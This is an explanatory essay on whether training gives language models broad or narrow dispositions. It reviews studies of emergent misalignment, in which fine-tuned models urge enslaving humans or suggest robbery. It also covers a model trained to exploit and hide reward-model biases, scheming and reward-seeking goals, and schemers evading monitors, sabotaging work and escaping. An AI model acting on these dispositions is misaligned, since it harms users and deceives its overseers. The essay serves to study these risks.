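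Even an early policy that loses reward may take a long time to disappear, as the corner policy did. Elliott and colleagues also gave the cheese-seeking policy an advantage by including scattered cheese from the start of training. If the cheese had stayed in the corner until the mouse went there almost every time, the mouse would rarely have found cheese elsewhere once the levels changed, so under their training rule it would have had very few rewards to learn from. Adding distinguishing levels late could therefore work less well than including the same number from the start, though neither study tested this.

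## Do language models learn one broad disposition or many narrow habits?

A language model has already learned about a wide range of people and motives from text before anyone trains it for a particular job. It therefore has many more possible dispositions to draw on than a mouse in a grid. To find out which of these training strengthens, researchers fine-tune the model, meaning they train it further on a smaller, more specialised data set.

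Suppose every example in that data set is a request for computer code, and every answer is code with a security flaw that the answer doesn't mention. The rules "write insecure code" and "harm people" both fit these data, because both produce such answers to requests for code. They lead to different answers only on other questions, such as how to make money quickly.

### A narrow task with broad effects

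Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this experiment in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with vulnerable code. It then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new tasks. They also asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade how harmful the answers were.

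About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. In some, the model claimed that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave violent advice. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues compared the model trained on insecure code with three others. One was trained to write secure code and another to comply with harmful requests. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. None of the three became broadly misaligned in the same way. The third is the most informative because "write insecure code" fits its training as well as it fits the original model's. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model's wider behaviour depends on what the answers imply about the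 assistant's intentions, since hiding a flaw from a user implies malice in a way that supplying one on request doesn't.

GPT-4o did not show the new disposition consistently. Most of its answers were still harmless, and misaligned ones became more common when the questions asked for answers in the form of Python code. In another experiment, the training data were number sequences from a model instructed to be evil, so they often included numbers such as 666. That training produced the most misalignment when the test questions were formatted like the training examples. The models had apparently learned a disposition that extended beyond the training task but did not appear in every context.

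Betley and colleagues also describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. Such a disposition makes certain answers more likely in many situations, but the model need not represent any outcome it is trying to bring about.

### A direction that many fine-tunings share

If training on bad code taught a model only a coding habit, we would not expect training on bad medical advice to have similar effects inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such similarities. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers about one subject at a time, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, while correct answers did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model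 trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money. Its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They compared the average activity of every feature before and after fine-tuning and selected 1,000 candidates, mainly those whose activity had risen most. To test whether these features affected behaviour, they added each one's direction to the activations and checked the model's answers. They kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

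The strongest of the ten features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced misalignment. The feature had become more active in every misaligned model they examined. Betley and colleagues cite a similar 2025 result by Soligo and colleagues, who found a direction in the activations whose removal reduces misaligned behaviour.

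These interventions are much better evidence than a large share of variance would be. OpenAI suggests predicting how a fine-tuned model will behave by asking what sort of person would do well at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere.

Although these models share a direction, they seem to have learned related dispositions with a common component rather than the same disposition. The insecure-code models were more likely to mention a desire for control, while the bad-advice models were more likely to give users harmful advice. Models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd or satirical replies than those trained on subtly wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues strengthened single features in the original model, none reproduced the pattern of any fine-tuned model. Subtracting the toxic persona almost eliminated misalignment after training on insecure code, but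 not after training on bad legal information.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) explains that common component differently. It proposes that safe behaviour in many domains relies on shared directions in the activations, so fine-tuning that weakens these directions in one domain also weakens safety in others. On this view, a model can become misaligned across domains by losing a good disposition, without learning a bad one.

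Loss of safety training can't fully explain broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Betley and colleagues saw it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had only been through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. After fine-tuning, that model answered every question with code, so they had to place the questions inside a web application. This makes it harder to distinguish broad misalignment from the model's learned habit of writing insecure code.

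### Is the broad disposition simpler?

"Be harmful" looks simpler than "be harmful when someone asks for code" because it has no condition. Every training example is a request for code, so the condition never improves a prediction. In Marty and colleagues' compression theory, such a condition therefore adds more bits than it saves.

If pointing to each concept takes 20 bits, the broad rule "be harmful" takes 20 bits, and the narrower rule "be harmful when someone asks for code" takes 40. But another narrow rule, "write vulnerable code", also takes 20 if the model has a single concept for it. It should also predict the training answers better than "be harmful", because a malicious assistant could do harm in many other ways. Counting bits therefore gives no clear reason to expect the model to learn the broad rule.

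A model can also learn a specific skill and a general disposition together, because gradient descent strengthens anything that lowers the loss. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning amplifies misaligned personas because they lower the loss by making the harmful training answers more probable. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, models trained on secure and insecure code differed in their coding before step 40 and in their broader alignment only after about that point. If training selected the broad rule because it was simpler and therefore quicker to learn, we might expect the opposite order.

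Models do learn to limit a behavior to certain conditions when ignoring those conditions would raise the loss. Betley and colleagues trained some models to be misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. The training data paired the trigger with insecure code and its absence with secure code, so the models had to tell the two cases apart. When the trigger was present, the misalignment still extended beyond coding, because nothing in the data separated coding from other requests.

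Soligo and colleagues (2026), cited in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), compared general and narrow solutions more directly. They found that a model reaches the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, judged by measures of efficiency and stability. These measures seem closer to weight size and parameter volume than to description length.

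Zhang and colleagues looked for a solution that fitted the training data equally well but caused less misalignment elsewhere. They repeatedly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, varying how the step size rose and fell during training. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score, and recorded the largest difference in alignment score.

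On the 24 questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, this difference was 16 to 17 points out of 100. However, when each score depends on so few questions, the largest of many noisy differences will be large. The difference fell to about 4 points on 200 general questions and about 2 on 320 questions about harmful behaviour. On those 320 questions, runs with lower training loss also tended to have lower alignment scores (correlation 0.84).

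So changing the step size does not seem to steer the model towards a narrow solution. But every run used the same model and data and adjusted only a small set of added weights, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the runs may have reached the same minimum. If a narrow solution exists but gradient descent rarely finds it, varying the step size might never reveal it.

### What pretraining makes cheap

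A general bias towards simplicity and the effects of pretraining can both favour the same broad disposition. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that the starting point for measuring simplicity may include a pretrained model's data or weights, but for an untrained network may consist only of common computing operations. "Behave like a villain" therefore takes very little extra information to specify in a model pretrained on thousands of stories with villains.

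One way to separate the two effects is to keep the candidate rules fixed and change only the pretraining data. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) did this with an artificial language in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. Each prompt encodes a sequence of hidden steps as strings of tokens. The domain determines which steps can follow one another, and the task determines which steps the network should repeat as its answer. Every task has two valid versions. For example, one version of a task requires the last step as the answer, and the other requires the first.

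Askin and colleagues call the first version aligned and the second misaligned, though neither is harmful. They pretrained a small GPT-2 model from scratch, trained it to use the aligned version everywhere, and then fine-tuned it on the misaligned version in a single domain and task. The spread of misalignment is the increase in misaligned answers in other domains.

| Share of misaligned answers in pretraining | Spread for the easiest task | Spread for the hardest task |
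|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | 15% to 18% | About 7% |
| 100% | 15% to 18% | About 15% |

For the hardest task, spread also rose from 20% to 37% of the misalignment in the fine-tuning domain, so the increase isn't just a result of that domain becoming more misaligned. The rules were equally long in every run, so a fixed preference for short rules can't explain the increase, which must come from what the network had already learned.

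The easiest task shows that earlier exposure to misaligned answers isn't always important. Askin and colleagues also found that misalignment spread further for tasks the model had learned well, possibly because the model used the same computation for such a task in every domain, so changing it for one domain would change it for the others. This comparison included only six tasks in a tiny network, so it mainly identifies a mechanism to look for in larger models.

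A related pattern appears in ordinary language. Researchers fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each on harmful answers for one topic (medicine, finance or sports) and one task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarisation). Misalignment spread more readily to the same task on another topic than to another task on the same topic. It also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling people what to do. The models' dispositions were therefore much broader than their training data, but still depended on the type of task.

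Reinforcement learning provides further evidence that large models already have what they need to become broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for giving incorrect answers. The reward was a single number, which conveys much less information than an example answer, but the model still became misaligned on other subjects. They conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of the model's written reasoning mentioned other personas, such as a "bad boy".

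Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's activations before fine-tuning predict how it will behave afterwards. They recorded the activations on the test questions and measured how far these pointed in each of 150 directions taken from randomly chosen activations. They then used these measurements to predict the model's alignment score on each question after fine-tuning. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores, whether the activations came from the pretrained model or from the version trained to follow instructions.

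The outcome therefore depends partly on something present before fine-tuning, but this may be a property of the questions. Askin and colleagues had a model rate how much room each prompt left for a coherent but harmful answer, without showing it any answers. Fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers more often to prompts with higher ratings. A request for investment advice leaves more room for harm than a request to summarise a passage about mathematics, and activations could reflect this difference even if they contained no information about the model's disposition.

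### One goal behind many biases

Marks and colleagues (2025) built a model that is a better candidate for having a single goal. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they trained it to believe 52 false claims about reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers during training. Two of these claims were that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is completely inappropriate, and that they penalise a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin. The model learned to exploit such biases, and further training taught it to hide them.

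Adding chocolate to recipes and avoiding a feature of Kotlin are unrelated habits, but both follow from the goal of getting high scores from reward models, combined with beliefs about which responses score highly. Marks and colleagues could test this explanation because they had trained the model to exploit only some of the described biases. A model with this goal should exploit the remaining biases too, whereas a model that had learned only separate habits should not.

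One of the held-out claims was that reward models give higher scores to Spanish answers that contain a colour word. *Diff Mining* compares a model's next-word probabilities before and after fine-tuning. On Spanish or multilingual text, this comparison picked out colour words. The claim had therefore affected the model's output even though the model had never been trained to exploit it.

This supports the idea of a unifying goal but doesn't establish it. The model had learned to associate Spanish answers with colour words, and a leftover association could make colour words more likely without any goal. To test this, researchers could tell the model that a new reward model dislikes colours. A model trying to please reward models should then avoid colour words, while a model with only the leftover association should keep using them.

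Marks and colleagues also designed the training to produce this objective. Their model shows that one goal can organise many unrelated behaviours, but it gives little evidence that ordinary training favours such a goal over separate habits. Whether ordinary training tends to produce reward-seekers is a further question.

### Models that contradict themselves

If a model has one stable disposition, its answers to the same question should be compatible. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* by asking each model 175 questions, 20 times per question. They chose clear questions with high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, because even a coherent model may vary its answers when a question is ambiguous or it has no preference. Another model then sorted the 20 answers to each question into groups, so that no single agent could sincerely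 hold answers from two different groups.

They measured the spread of the answers by their entropy:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all 20 answers are compatible, H is 0. If they split evenly between two incompatible positions, H is 0.69 with natural logarithms. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of positions, which is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

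Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave an average of about 1.06 positions per question. The narrowly fine-tuned models, all based on GPT-4.1, were less consistent. Fine-tuning raised the average entropy by 0.10 to 0.85, which multiplies the effective number of positions by 1.1 to 2.3. Asked 20 times to describe itself, a model fine-tuned on insecure code gave five incompatible identities.

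Another model had been fine-tuned on harmless-looking facts that together match the biography of Adolf Hitler. Earlier researchers had reported that it adopted Hitler's persona, and when Graham and colleagues asked the model who it was, it often said it was Hitler. But it was equally likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?". A model playing a character should give that identity only to itself, not to the user, so this looks more like a strong association than a persona.

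These contradictions are strong evidence against treating such models as single agents with stable aims, but weaker evidence against a broad disposition. Fine-tuning could make several harmful characters more likely, with each answer drawing on a different one. The insecure-code model could then be harmful in many domains while describing itself differently each time. This explanation would also fit Wang and colleagues' ten features.

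General damage to the models might also explain part of the inconsistency. The two least consistent models had lost 20 and 16 percentage points on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems. Most of the others had lost no mathematical ability, so such damage can't explain all of the inconsistency. Adding more reasoning to the training answers helped but did not restore the original consistency. Mixing harmless data into the training of two models with political biases did restore it, although Graham and colleagues ran only a few such trials. Some of the incoherence may therefore come from the narrow training data, and a model that became misaligned during broader training might be more consistent.

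### Explaining a trait during training

Training a model on insecure code has strange effects, but they largely disappear when the users in the training examples ask for insecure code. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They change the training examples by adding an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, but leave the answers unchanged. They then remove the instruction when they test the model.

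In the simplest experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary training, the model used both Spanish and capitals on new questions. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never spoke Spanish in the test but still often used capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, it rarely used capitals but still often spoke Spanish. All these models trained on the same answers, so the answers alone did not determine which trait carried over.

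Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training does less to change the model's behaviour in general. The formula for gradient starvation shows how this could work. If the instruction raises the model's probability p of speaking Spanish from 0.01 to 0.98, the factor 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.02. This makes the training signal for speaking Spanish about 50 times weaker, while the signal for using capitals stays about the same.

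The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced broad misalignment from three data sets: one of insecure code, one of answers that exploited the way a task was scored, and one that contained only unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each data set.

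Whether an instruction prevents misalignment depends on what it leads the model to expect. If the models had merely learned to behave badly whenever an instruction was present, any distinctive instruction should work. But a meaningless trigger did not prevent misalignment, and neither did a placebo that closely resembled an effective instruction but left out the flawed code. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked only after the model had learned them.

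This is hard to explain by the simplicity of the candidate rules alone, since the instruction doesn't change the length of either "be harmful" or "write insecure code." The persona explanation fits better, because an instruction to be malicious already activates a harmful character, so training doesn't need to make that character more likely by default. A compression account could also work if it measured how much information it takes to change the model from its current state, which depends on both the pretrained weights and the instruction.

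The data set of unpopular tastes is harder to reconcile with the idea that models learn "be harmful" because it fits their training, since liking bad recorder music harms nobody. Zhang and colleagues also found broad misalignment after training models on real chemistry answers from an online forum. Even the answers with the most votes caused it, though the least popular answers caused more. These data may have moved the models away from their usual behaviour as assistants without containing any examples of malice. That would fit losing a shared good disposition at least as well as learning a bad one.

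Whichever explanation is right, the change is usually easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment almost to zero, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. Askin and colleagues found that training on good answers from almost any combination of topic and task restored alignment. A broad disposition can therefore spread good behaviour as readily as bad, although these tests can't show whether the network still contains the mechanism for producing harmful answers.

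Inoculation may also leave part of the unwanted disposition in place. Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models could still show broad misalignment when given the instruction "You write insecure code", which they had not used in training and which doesn't ask for malice. They can't fully explain this. Measuring the toxic persona feature in these models, with and without such instructions, would help show whether inoculation prevents the disposition from growing or mainly limits when it appears.

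## Does a preference for simplicity favour intended goals, reward-seeking or scheming?

A model fine-tuned on insecure code often gives visibly misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Reward-seekers and schemers would be harder to notice, because both could earn a perfect score in training without sharing the intended goal. A reward-seeker aims to score well on the training signal itself, while a schemer scores well as a means to some other, longer-term goal. Some researchers expect training to produce schemers because a schemer's goal can be very simple.

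### An argument from short programs

Evan Hubinger gives a compact version of this argument in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019):

1. Some very short programs are powerful optimisers. They combine a simple objective with a search procedure that can use a lot of computation.
2. The shortest program that solves a sufficiently complex task is probably one of these optimisers.
3. Many of them would gain something if training selected them, such as a chance to act against their developers later. They would therefore perform well in training.
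4. Most possible objectives, and especially the very simple ones, differ from what the developers intended.
5. A training process that selects the shortest successful program is therefore unlikely to produce one with the intended goal.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that many different objectives lead to good performance. Almost any long-term goal could do so if the model understood its training and performed well to protect that goal, like the network that went to corner A first. Training that favoured simple goals would then have a huge range of goals to select from.

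Hubinger acknowledges that the argument doesn't carry over directly to real machine learning, because it concerns an ideal process that compares programs by length and ignores how long they take to run. A schemer has to spend time checking whether it is still in training, and a model with the intended goal doesn't. Developers might therefore hope to avoid schemers by selecting for fast programs instead of short ones. Hubinger examined whether this would work for minimal circuits, the smallest arrangements of simple operations that solve a task. These circuits have no loops, so every operation adds to their size.

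Hubinger's counterexample uses tasks that require learning, such as labelling a new image given some labelled ones. With enough such tasks, a table of all the answers would be enormous, so the smallest circuit might instead train a model on the labelled images and run it. The circuit is small because its training method is fast, but the models it finds may not be. If the method tends to find short programs, it may find a deceptive one for at least one task. Hubinger then merges all the tasks into one that starts by picking a task at random. The same circuit is the smallest for the merged task, so the smallest circuit is sometimes deceptive.

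The proof is short and depends heavily on its assumptions. One commenter on the post pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would hold for any property of behaviour. Another doubted that the smallest circuit would train a model, since a circuit that already contained good rules for each task might be smaller. Hubinger concludes that a penalty on computation can't guarantee safety by itself but might still help.

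### How much simpler could a schemer's goal be?

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines the simplicity argument in detail. One way to test it is to compare the simplest intended, reward-seeking and scheming goals that could earn a high reward.

| Kind of goal | Example | Why the model scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Specified goal | Follow instructions helpfully and honestly | Training rewards exactly this |
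| Misgeneralised goal | Go to the corner | It happens to match the reward in training |
| Reward | Get a high score on the current run | Scoring well is the goal |
| Goal that motivates scheming | Maximise hydrogen in the long run | Scoring well helps the model to gain power later |

The specified goal is whatever the reward measures, so it matches the intended goal only if the developers chose the reward well. It can be simple. If training rewards an agent for collecting gold coins, a schemer's goal could hardly be much simpler than that. Hubinger and co-authors have suggested that the objective of pretraining, "minimise next-token prediction error", is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals.

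Carlsmith therefore considers a case more favourable to the argument, in which the specified goal involves a complex concept such as honesty. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 such concepts, or at most a million parameters per concept on average. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would then save at most 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the model.

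Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to understand what its developers reward. The goal needs only a pointer to that concept, which takes no more than about 50 bits on average even if the model has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) concepts. At one parameter per bit, the simplest possible goal could save at most about 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith does not put much trust in this picture of goals as pointers to numbered concepts, but thinks the true difference is probably very small too.

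The importance of a 50-bit difference depends on how simplicity affects training. If simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other uses, one part in 20 billion is negligible. But if the probability of a solution halves with each extra bit, as the simplicity bound allows for networks with random weights, a solution that is 50 bits simpler is about 10¹⁵ times more likely. Under the same rule, a schemer that needed 60 extra bits for reasoning about when to cooperate would lose the whole advantage of its simpler goal. Nobody has measured how much simpler a schemer's goal is or how many bits the extra reasoning needs.

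If training always found the simplest goal that leads to good performance, and "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, then a model trained to collect gold coins should end up pursuing hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts that this would happen. One could reply that training makes some concepts easier to use as goals because they come up so often. But the specified goal and the reward also come up often, so the same effect would reduce the schemer's advantage.

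Strong selection for simplicity could even remove the reason to scheme, because performing well in training would not protect a model's goal if gradient descent kept simplifying it anyway. In Elliott and colleagues' experiment with a cheese-seeking mouse, the network kept getting simpler after its behaviour had settled, although they measured the simplicity of the whole network, not of its goal.

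Carlsmith's more fundamental objection is that the usual justification for Occam's razor doesn't apply to goals. A learner that prefers simple hypotheses often predicts well because many patterns in the world are simple, which could explain why successful learning methods have a simplicity bias. But unless there are objective moral truths, there is no "true goal" to discover, so a simple goal is no more accurate than a complex one. Developers do intend a particular goal, but when several goals fit the training equally well, nothing rewards the network for guessing the intended one. A bias that helps with facts might still affect goals, much as some people prefer a simple morality without believing that any morality is true. The objection therefore removes one reason to expect simple goals, but doesn't show that training won't produce them.

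### The cost of a schemer's extra reasoning

A schemer has to work out that performing well serves its goal, and it has to keep checking whether to stop cooperating yet. Carlsmith thinks the first task is probably easy for a capable model, but the checking may be hard when developers monitor the model closely and set traps for it. He compares it to planning a crime in a state where the police constantly offer people fake opportunities to commit one. A schemer that also sabotages its developers' work before it escapes has to hide the sabotage too, and it loses reward whenever the sabotage makes its own work worse.

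Carlsmith roughly compares the computation used by the extra reasoning with the parameters saved by a simpler goal. A network with 1,000 layers might perform up to 10,000 sequential steps of computation for each input. If deciding to cooperate takes ten of those steps, it uses 0.1% of the steps available for the task. By his earlier estimate, a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal.

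He admits that the comparison is fragile. A percentage of computing time and a percentage of parameters are different quantities, and no one knows how strongly gradient descent favours saving each. A network could do some of the reasoning in parallel with its other work, or store the conclusion "do well in training" and skip the reasoning. But if the stored conclusion produced good behaviour directly, training could remove the schemer's long-term goal that led to it.

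Carlsmith also considers two people who stack bricks for a million years, one because they love it and one for the money. The one who loves it might well become better at it, because all of that person's tastes and habits concern bricks. A model whose goals concern the task itself could have a similar advantage over a schemer, but he gives this argument little weight.

These differences are all small, so they matter only if training optimises hard enough to select on them. Stopping training slightly earlier might have a larger effect than 0.1% of the computing time. Carlsmith still put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than humans, and has gone through standard training on long, varied tasks. He bases that figure less on the simplicity of schemers' goals than on a looser argument that a model could become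 a schemer in many ways, and he knows of no strong reason why training would avoid them all.

### Does counting goals prove too much?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this reasoning altogether. They point out that the same kind of counting would predict that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training problems perfectly has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to most other problems, so someone who treated them as equally likely would have wrongly expected the network to fail on new problems.

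The network could also have represented solutions that fail on new images. Belrose and Pope describe work by Goldstein and colleagues, who trained image classifiers with a loss that rewarded mistakes on held-out images. These classifiers got almost every training image right but did no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training started in the same space of weights, with such solutions close by, and still reached 98.5% accuracy on new images.

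Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, raises the same objection using a classic puzzle about drawing a random chord across a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the largest equilateral triangle inside the circle is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on how one picks the chord. The post still accepts that our ignorance should leave us uncertain about the goals of future systems.

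In his reply, Carlsmith separates two claims. The first is that counting failed to predict how networks generalise, so it should carry no weight in predicting their goals. The second is that the success of ordinary training reveals a bias that works against schemers. He answers the first with an analogy about Bob, who lives in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If all we know is that Bob ate out, a Chinese restaurant is a reasonable guess. Learning that he recently played golf, even though the city has many more cinemas than golf courses, shouldn't change that guess much.

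The second claim would be much stronger evidence, but it requires describing the bias as a preference for some property that networks which generalise have and schemers lack. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, so the argument again depends on whether schemers are simple.

This reply seems right about the main point of disagreement. Unlike an overfitted network, a schemer would do well on new examples of the same kind as the training data, since it has the same reason to perform well on them. Success on ordinary test sets therefore can't show that training avoids schemers. But the parody shows that counting goals without weighting them is unreliable. Experiments with random weights support this, because a few simple functions were far more likely than the average function.

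Several commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay defend a weighted version of the counting argument. One says the simplicity and counting arguments are two forms of the same argument, since a short specification leaves many bits free and so can be completed in many ways. Another finds it odd to call this counting when the weights determine the result, and points out that agents trained on a few CoinRun levels with the coin away from its usual place mostly learned to collect it, rather than to follow some bizarre rule that fitted those exceptions.

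CoinRun agents give some reason to expect fairly natural generalisation from similar systems. But the agents had no understanding of their training, so they could not have learned to scheme.

Belrose and Pope also think two biases work against schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change slowly with their inputs, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. They also describe deep networks as behaving like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning difficult. Both ideas are plausible, but models can learn sharp switches when training rewards them, as the models with trigger words did. A schemer's switch, however, would have to come from its reasoning, because training never rewards it directly. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously at 0.1% or less,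 which is hard to justify from these two biases alone.

### Would gradient descent build a search at all?

Hubinger assumes that the shortest program for a hard task is one that searches for good actions. Even if that is true, gradient descent may not favour the shortest program. Human programmers often write short code that leaves extra work to the computer, because their own time is scarce. But a network has a fixed number of layers, which favours habits over long searches, and penalties on large weights don't necessarily favour short programs.

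A search that can serve any goal is also inefficient. Belrose and Pope cite Beren Millidge's argument that a system with a separate, replaceable goal has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal but could matter for others. A system trained for one purpose can discard that information and take shortcuts. Belrose and Pope expect networks to learn bundles of heuristics for particular contexts, which people may describe as goals.

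They add that an explicit objective inside a system need not control what the system does overall. In their example, a hospital planner asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Given more and more plans to choose from, the planner would be more likely to find ones that fool the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating theatre and never operating, than to start blackmailing the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery. However, this is partly because the classifier has seen only ordinary medical plans, and a model that represents outcomes more broadly could behave differently.

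Search has an advantage where shortcuts are rare. A mouse in mazes with random walls can't rely on a fixed route, and a network that faces very many different tasks may not have room for separate rules for each. Language models that reason in writing can also get around the limit on the number of layers by using thousands of words to compare plans, so the objection to search is weaker for them than for networks that had to answer at once. But developers can see at least part of that reasoning, and a model can weigh plans in writing without having a long-term goal.

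### When several motives are equally fit

The behavioural selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris proposed in December 2025, explains which motives survive training through the actions they cause, leaving aside how a network implements them. *Fitness-Seekers*, a later essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, summarises and extends the model. A motive leads to actions, the actions earn reward, and the reward leads to weight updates that strengthen the motive. The motive then influences the network's behaviour after training. A motive is fit to the extent that its actions in training produce that influence.

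A model can aim at different points in this chain. A fitness-seeker aims at the influence itself or at something just before it, such as reward. A schemer aims at something the influence makes possible, such as power in the distant future. A model can also aim at earlier points, such as passing a particular test or pleasing a user. None of these aims earns the most reward in every situation, but a mixture of them might.

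A perfect fitness-seeker, a perfect schemer and a perfect mixture of habits would all behave the same way in training, so they would all get the same reward. Which one training produces therefore depends on what Redwood Research calls "implicit priors", which include simplicity. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have one goal that applies in every context, and training may reinforce such a goal more often than a habit that applies in only a few. This advantage is separate from the advantage of a goal that takes few bits to specify.

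Schemers need a further piece of reasoning, roughly "pursue reward only while it serves my long-term goal". If training never requires the second half of that rule, the circuitry for it may weaken, much as weight decay shrinks a memorising circuit that a network no longer needs. The schemer may then turn into a fitness-seeker. This is plausible, but nobody has tracked such a change in a real schemer.

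The same considerations don't single out reward as the goal. An agent could care about the reward for the whole run, or about the return on each action, the quantity Gₜ in the REINFORCE formula. Most reinforcement learning for language models gives one reward at the end of a run. Without discounting, the return on every action then equals the reward for the run, so the two goals lead to the same behaviour. They could lead to different behaviour if training gave different actions different rewards. A model could also aim to be the one developers choose to deploy, and give up reward now if a high score would expose it. Redwood Research considers this goal about as plausible as reward-seeking and harder to detect.

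The model largely leaves out how gradient descent would find each motive and how a system's motives might change once it reflected on them. A system with the intended goal can be as fit as a reward-seeker or a schemer, but only if the rewards are correct.

### When the reward is wrong

Suppose that on one question in every hundred, a grader approves a wrong answer and rejects the right one. A model that always gives the right answer loses 1% of the reward, while a reward-seeker that can predict the grader's mistakes loses nothing, so the intended goal fits the training signal less well. If the intended goal is simpler, a simplicity bias could protect it only until enough data had accumulated, as with the engineer's flawed labels. Reward-seeking has the advantage from the start if it is the simpler goal. Nobody has measured the complexity of either goal in a language model.

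A model trained on a flawed reward might learn a separate habit, such as skipping difficult tests, for each of the grader's mistakes, rather than becoming a general reward-seeker. But as the mistakes become more numerous and varied, a single rule like "do whatever the grader rewards" should become the simpler way to fit them all.

Correcting the grader removes the penalty on the intended goal but does not give it an advantage. In CoinRun, developers could move the coin to make the proxy fail. But a reward-seeker that knows what the grader rewards will succeed on every level where the reward is correct, so more varied training can't distinguish it from a model with the intended goal. Inoculation prompting changes the instructions instead of the grader. If the instructions permit a trick that the grader rewards, a model that just follows instructions can use the trick and earn the full reward.

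### Reward-seeking in recent models

The most direct evidence so far comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The researchers changed what models believed about their grader and measured how this changed their behaviour. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy was trained on documents in which the grader prefers a certain style of code and users prefer the opposite, and the other on documents in which these preferences are reversed. The documents described only the preferences and gave no examples of models acting on them.

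The measure is the difference in log-odds between the two copies:

Δ = logit R(grader prefers f, users prefer not-f) − logit R(grader prefers not-f, users prefer f)

R is the share of answers in style f, and logit p means log(p / (1 − p)). A positive value means that the model's answers favour the grader's preference over the users'. It matters that these preferences conflict, because a model that has learned only what the grader likes might reasonably infer that users like it too.

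To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of coding tasks. This may be because the original model already tended to favour the grader.

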